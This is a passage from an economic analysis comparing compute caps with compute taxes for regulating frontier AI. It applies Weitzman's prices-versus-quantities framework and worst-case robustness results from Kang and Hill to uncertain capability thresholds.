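In the first worked example, marginal damage on the steep curve rises by 8 per unit, marginal value falls by 2, and p is 20. The right side is then almost 30, so the compute tax is better than the cap despite the steep damage. The compute tax loses about 0.03, compared with 0.20 for the cap and 3.20 for a constant tax on capability.

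The advantage depends on the assumed relation between computing power and capability. If each unit of capability took ten times as much computing power as the last, the tax would rise so quickly that it would hardly differ from a cap. The slope of damage also depends on whether damage is plotted against capability or computing power. With w = 7, each unit of capability adds the same expected damage, but each unit of computing power adds less than the one before.

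### When compute doesn't determine capability

A compute cap guarantees a level of capability only if the regulator knows what developers can do with the permitted computing power. Suppose the threshold is again known to be 7, but capability turns out one unit higher or lower than the regulator expects, with equal probability. To be safe, the regulator has to aim for 6, and developers end up at 7 or 5. If they end up at 5, society forgoes two units that are together worth 8 on average, so the cap's expected loss rises from 0 to 4.

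The tax's loss depends on what developers know. A constant charge for each doubling of computing power equals a constant charge per unit of capability if the link between computing power and capability is certain. If developers know how productive their computing power is, they adjust the amount they use until the last unit of capability is worth the charge. They reach the same level of capability as before, so the tax still loses 6 and the cap's lead shrinks from 6 to 2. If the link could be off by 1.5 units in either direction, the cap would lose 6.75 and the tax would be better.

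If developers discover the error only after training, the tax has to allow for it too. A safe tax is now 6, and capability could be 7, 5, 3 or 1, depending on the value of e and the error in the link. The expected loss is 12, so the cap's advantage over the tax grows from 6 to 8. An uncertain link therefore weakens the cap's guarantee in both cases, but it favours the tax only if developers can predict what their computing power will achieve. They can probably predict this for small changes to existing methods, but less reliably for a new training technique.

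### Average harm without a trusted correlation

All these expected losses depend on probabilities that the regulator might not trust. Kang also applies the worst-case test to a version of Weitzman's problem in which the regulator knows the average marginal harm and the distribution of the industry's costs, but not how the two are related. Kang assumes that the marginal benefit of reducing the harm doesn't change with the amount of reduction. Weitzman's rule would then favour a price, but Kang finds that the best policy is a fixed quantity.

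The case with w = 7 shows why. Marginal damage averages 5.7, and the ordinary calculation favours a tax of that size. But suppose the regulator knows only the average. In the worst case for the tax, marginal damage is 11.4 when e is +2 and zero when e is −2. The tax then lets developers reach 6.3 when capability is dangerous and holds them to 2.3 when it is harmless. The average result is −0.2, slightly worse than building nothing. A cap at 4.3 keeps capability the same in both cases, so expected damage depends only on average marginal damage, and the result is still 9.2.

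As in Kang's main model, the result reverses if the regulator knows that harm tends to be lower when capability is more valuable. It also weakens if there are limits on how bad the harm could be. In the main model, people's consumption benefits others by different amounts, and a regulator that knows the smallest and largest possible marginal benefit should subsidize consumption at a higher rate up to a certain quantity and a lower rate above it. For a harmful activity, the equivalent would be a low tax up to some level and a higher tax beyond it, with the higher tax becoming a ceiling if the possible harm is large enough.

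Kang's uncertainty about the correlation fits frontier AI well, since nobody has good evidence on whether unexpectedly valuable systems are also unexpectedly dangerous. Other assumptions fit less well:

- Marginal harm is constant. Kang considers this reasonable for an industry with a small overall effect on the environment, but frontier developers could account for nearly all of the relevant danger. It holds in the model only because beliefs about the threshold are uniform over a wide range.
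- The regulator knows average marginal harm. For AI, this would require an agreed probability of catastrophe and an agreed size of loss. Without them, the regulator might know that it wants a ceiling but not where to put it.
- The regulator knows the distribution of costs. Kang's reason is that policymakers often have information about technology and the cost of compliance. For AI, the cost is the value of forgone capability, which is much harder to estimate.

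### Worst cases for the value curve

*Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill 2024) drops the assumption that the regulator knows the distribution of costs. Instead, the regulator considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy with the lowest expected total cost under the worst of them. If the set contains only one distribution, this is the ordinary expected-value calculation behind Weitzman's rule. Hill proves that the best permit policy is never worse than the best tax when the evidence gives only upper and lower bounds on costs and their slopes.

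His condition for permits to be strictly better depends on the flattest cost curve that the evidence allows. In AI terms, let b be the slope of marginal value in the case where forgoing capability is most costly, and b₀ the smallest slope that the regulator can't rule out. If there is some uncertainty about how developers would respond to the tax, a cap is strictly better when

d > b × b₀/(b − b₀).

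With b = 2, marginal damage has to rise by only 0.67 per unit if b₀ = 0.5, and by about 0.11 if b₀ = 0.1. Weitzman's rule would require more than 2. If the regulator can't rule out a completely flat value curve, any upward slope in marginal damage is enough.

The tax does badly in Hill's worst case because it causes too much restraint. Forgoing the first units of capability is as costly as the regulator feared, but the cost per unit hardly rises after that. Developers facing the tax therefore give up far more capability than the regulator intended, while each extra unit of restraint adds less valuable safety. So Hill's result supports a cap partly because it prevents unnecessary losses, and doesn't depend on a tax failing to prevent a catastrophe.

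When the regulator trusts some probabilities but not others, Hill gives a lower bound on the cap's advantage. With simplified curves and in the same AI terms, it is

(σ²/2)(d − b) + (ε²/2)(d − b × b₀/(b − b₀)).

Here σ² is the variance in capability under the tax that the regulator can describe with probabilities, and ε is how far the whole distribution could shift without contradicting the evidence. On the gentle damage curve, where d is 0.5 and b is 2, the first term favours the tax, but if b₀ is 0.2, the second term outweighs it when ε exceeds about 2.3σ.

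Hill's description of the evidence fits AI at least as well as it fits climate policy. He found that the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change roughly bounds the marginal cost of cutting emissions but gives little information about its slope. He contacted 14 of the relevant chapter's 16 lead authors. Five replied, including the lead author of the relevant section, who didn't believe there were any established results on the slope. No comparable set of estimates exists for the marginal value of frontier AI capability.

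His assumptions about the shapes of the curves are harder to accept. He assumes that marginal damage always rises with capability, but with an uncertain threshold it can stay at zero, jump and later fall. The proof that a cap is never worse seems to rely mainly on the shape of the cost curve, so that result may still hold. The condition for a strict advantage uses the slope of marginal damage at the best level, and that slope may not exist if marginal damage jumps there. He also assumes that marginal value falls as capability rises, which might not be true where AI takes over new tasks.

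The result also requires policymakers to be sufficiently averse to uncertainty. Hill considers policymakers who give some weight to the best case as well as the worst, and finds that permits usually remain better if the worst case gets enough weight. Without that aversion, neither instrument is systematically better.

If the regulator also plans for the worst case when estimating the threshold, the choice between a cap and a tax may not matter. With w = 7, the threshold could be as low as 0. The regulator would then allow no capability at all, because passing the threshold causes damage of 80 and even unlimited development is worth at most 72. A cap at zero or a tax of 12 would achieve this equally well. If the regulator could rule out thresholds below 2, it would allow a capability of 2, worth 18 on average. It therefore needs evidence about the lowest possible threshold more than it needs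 a better estimate of either slope.
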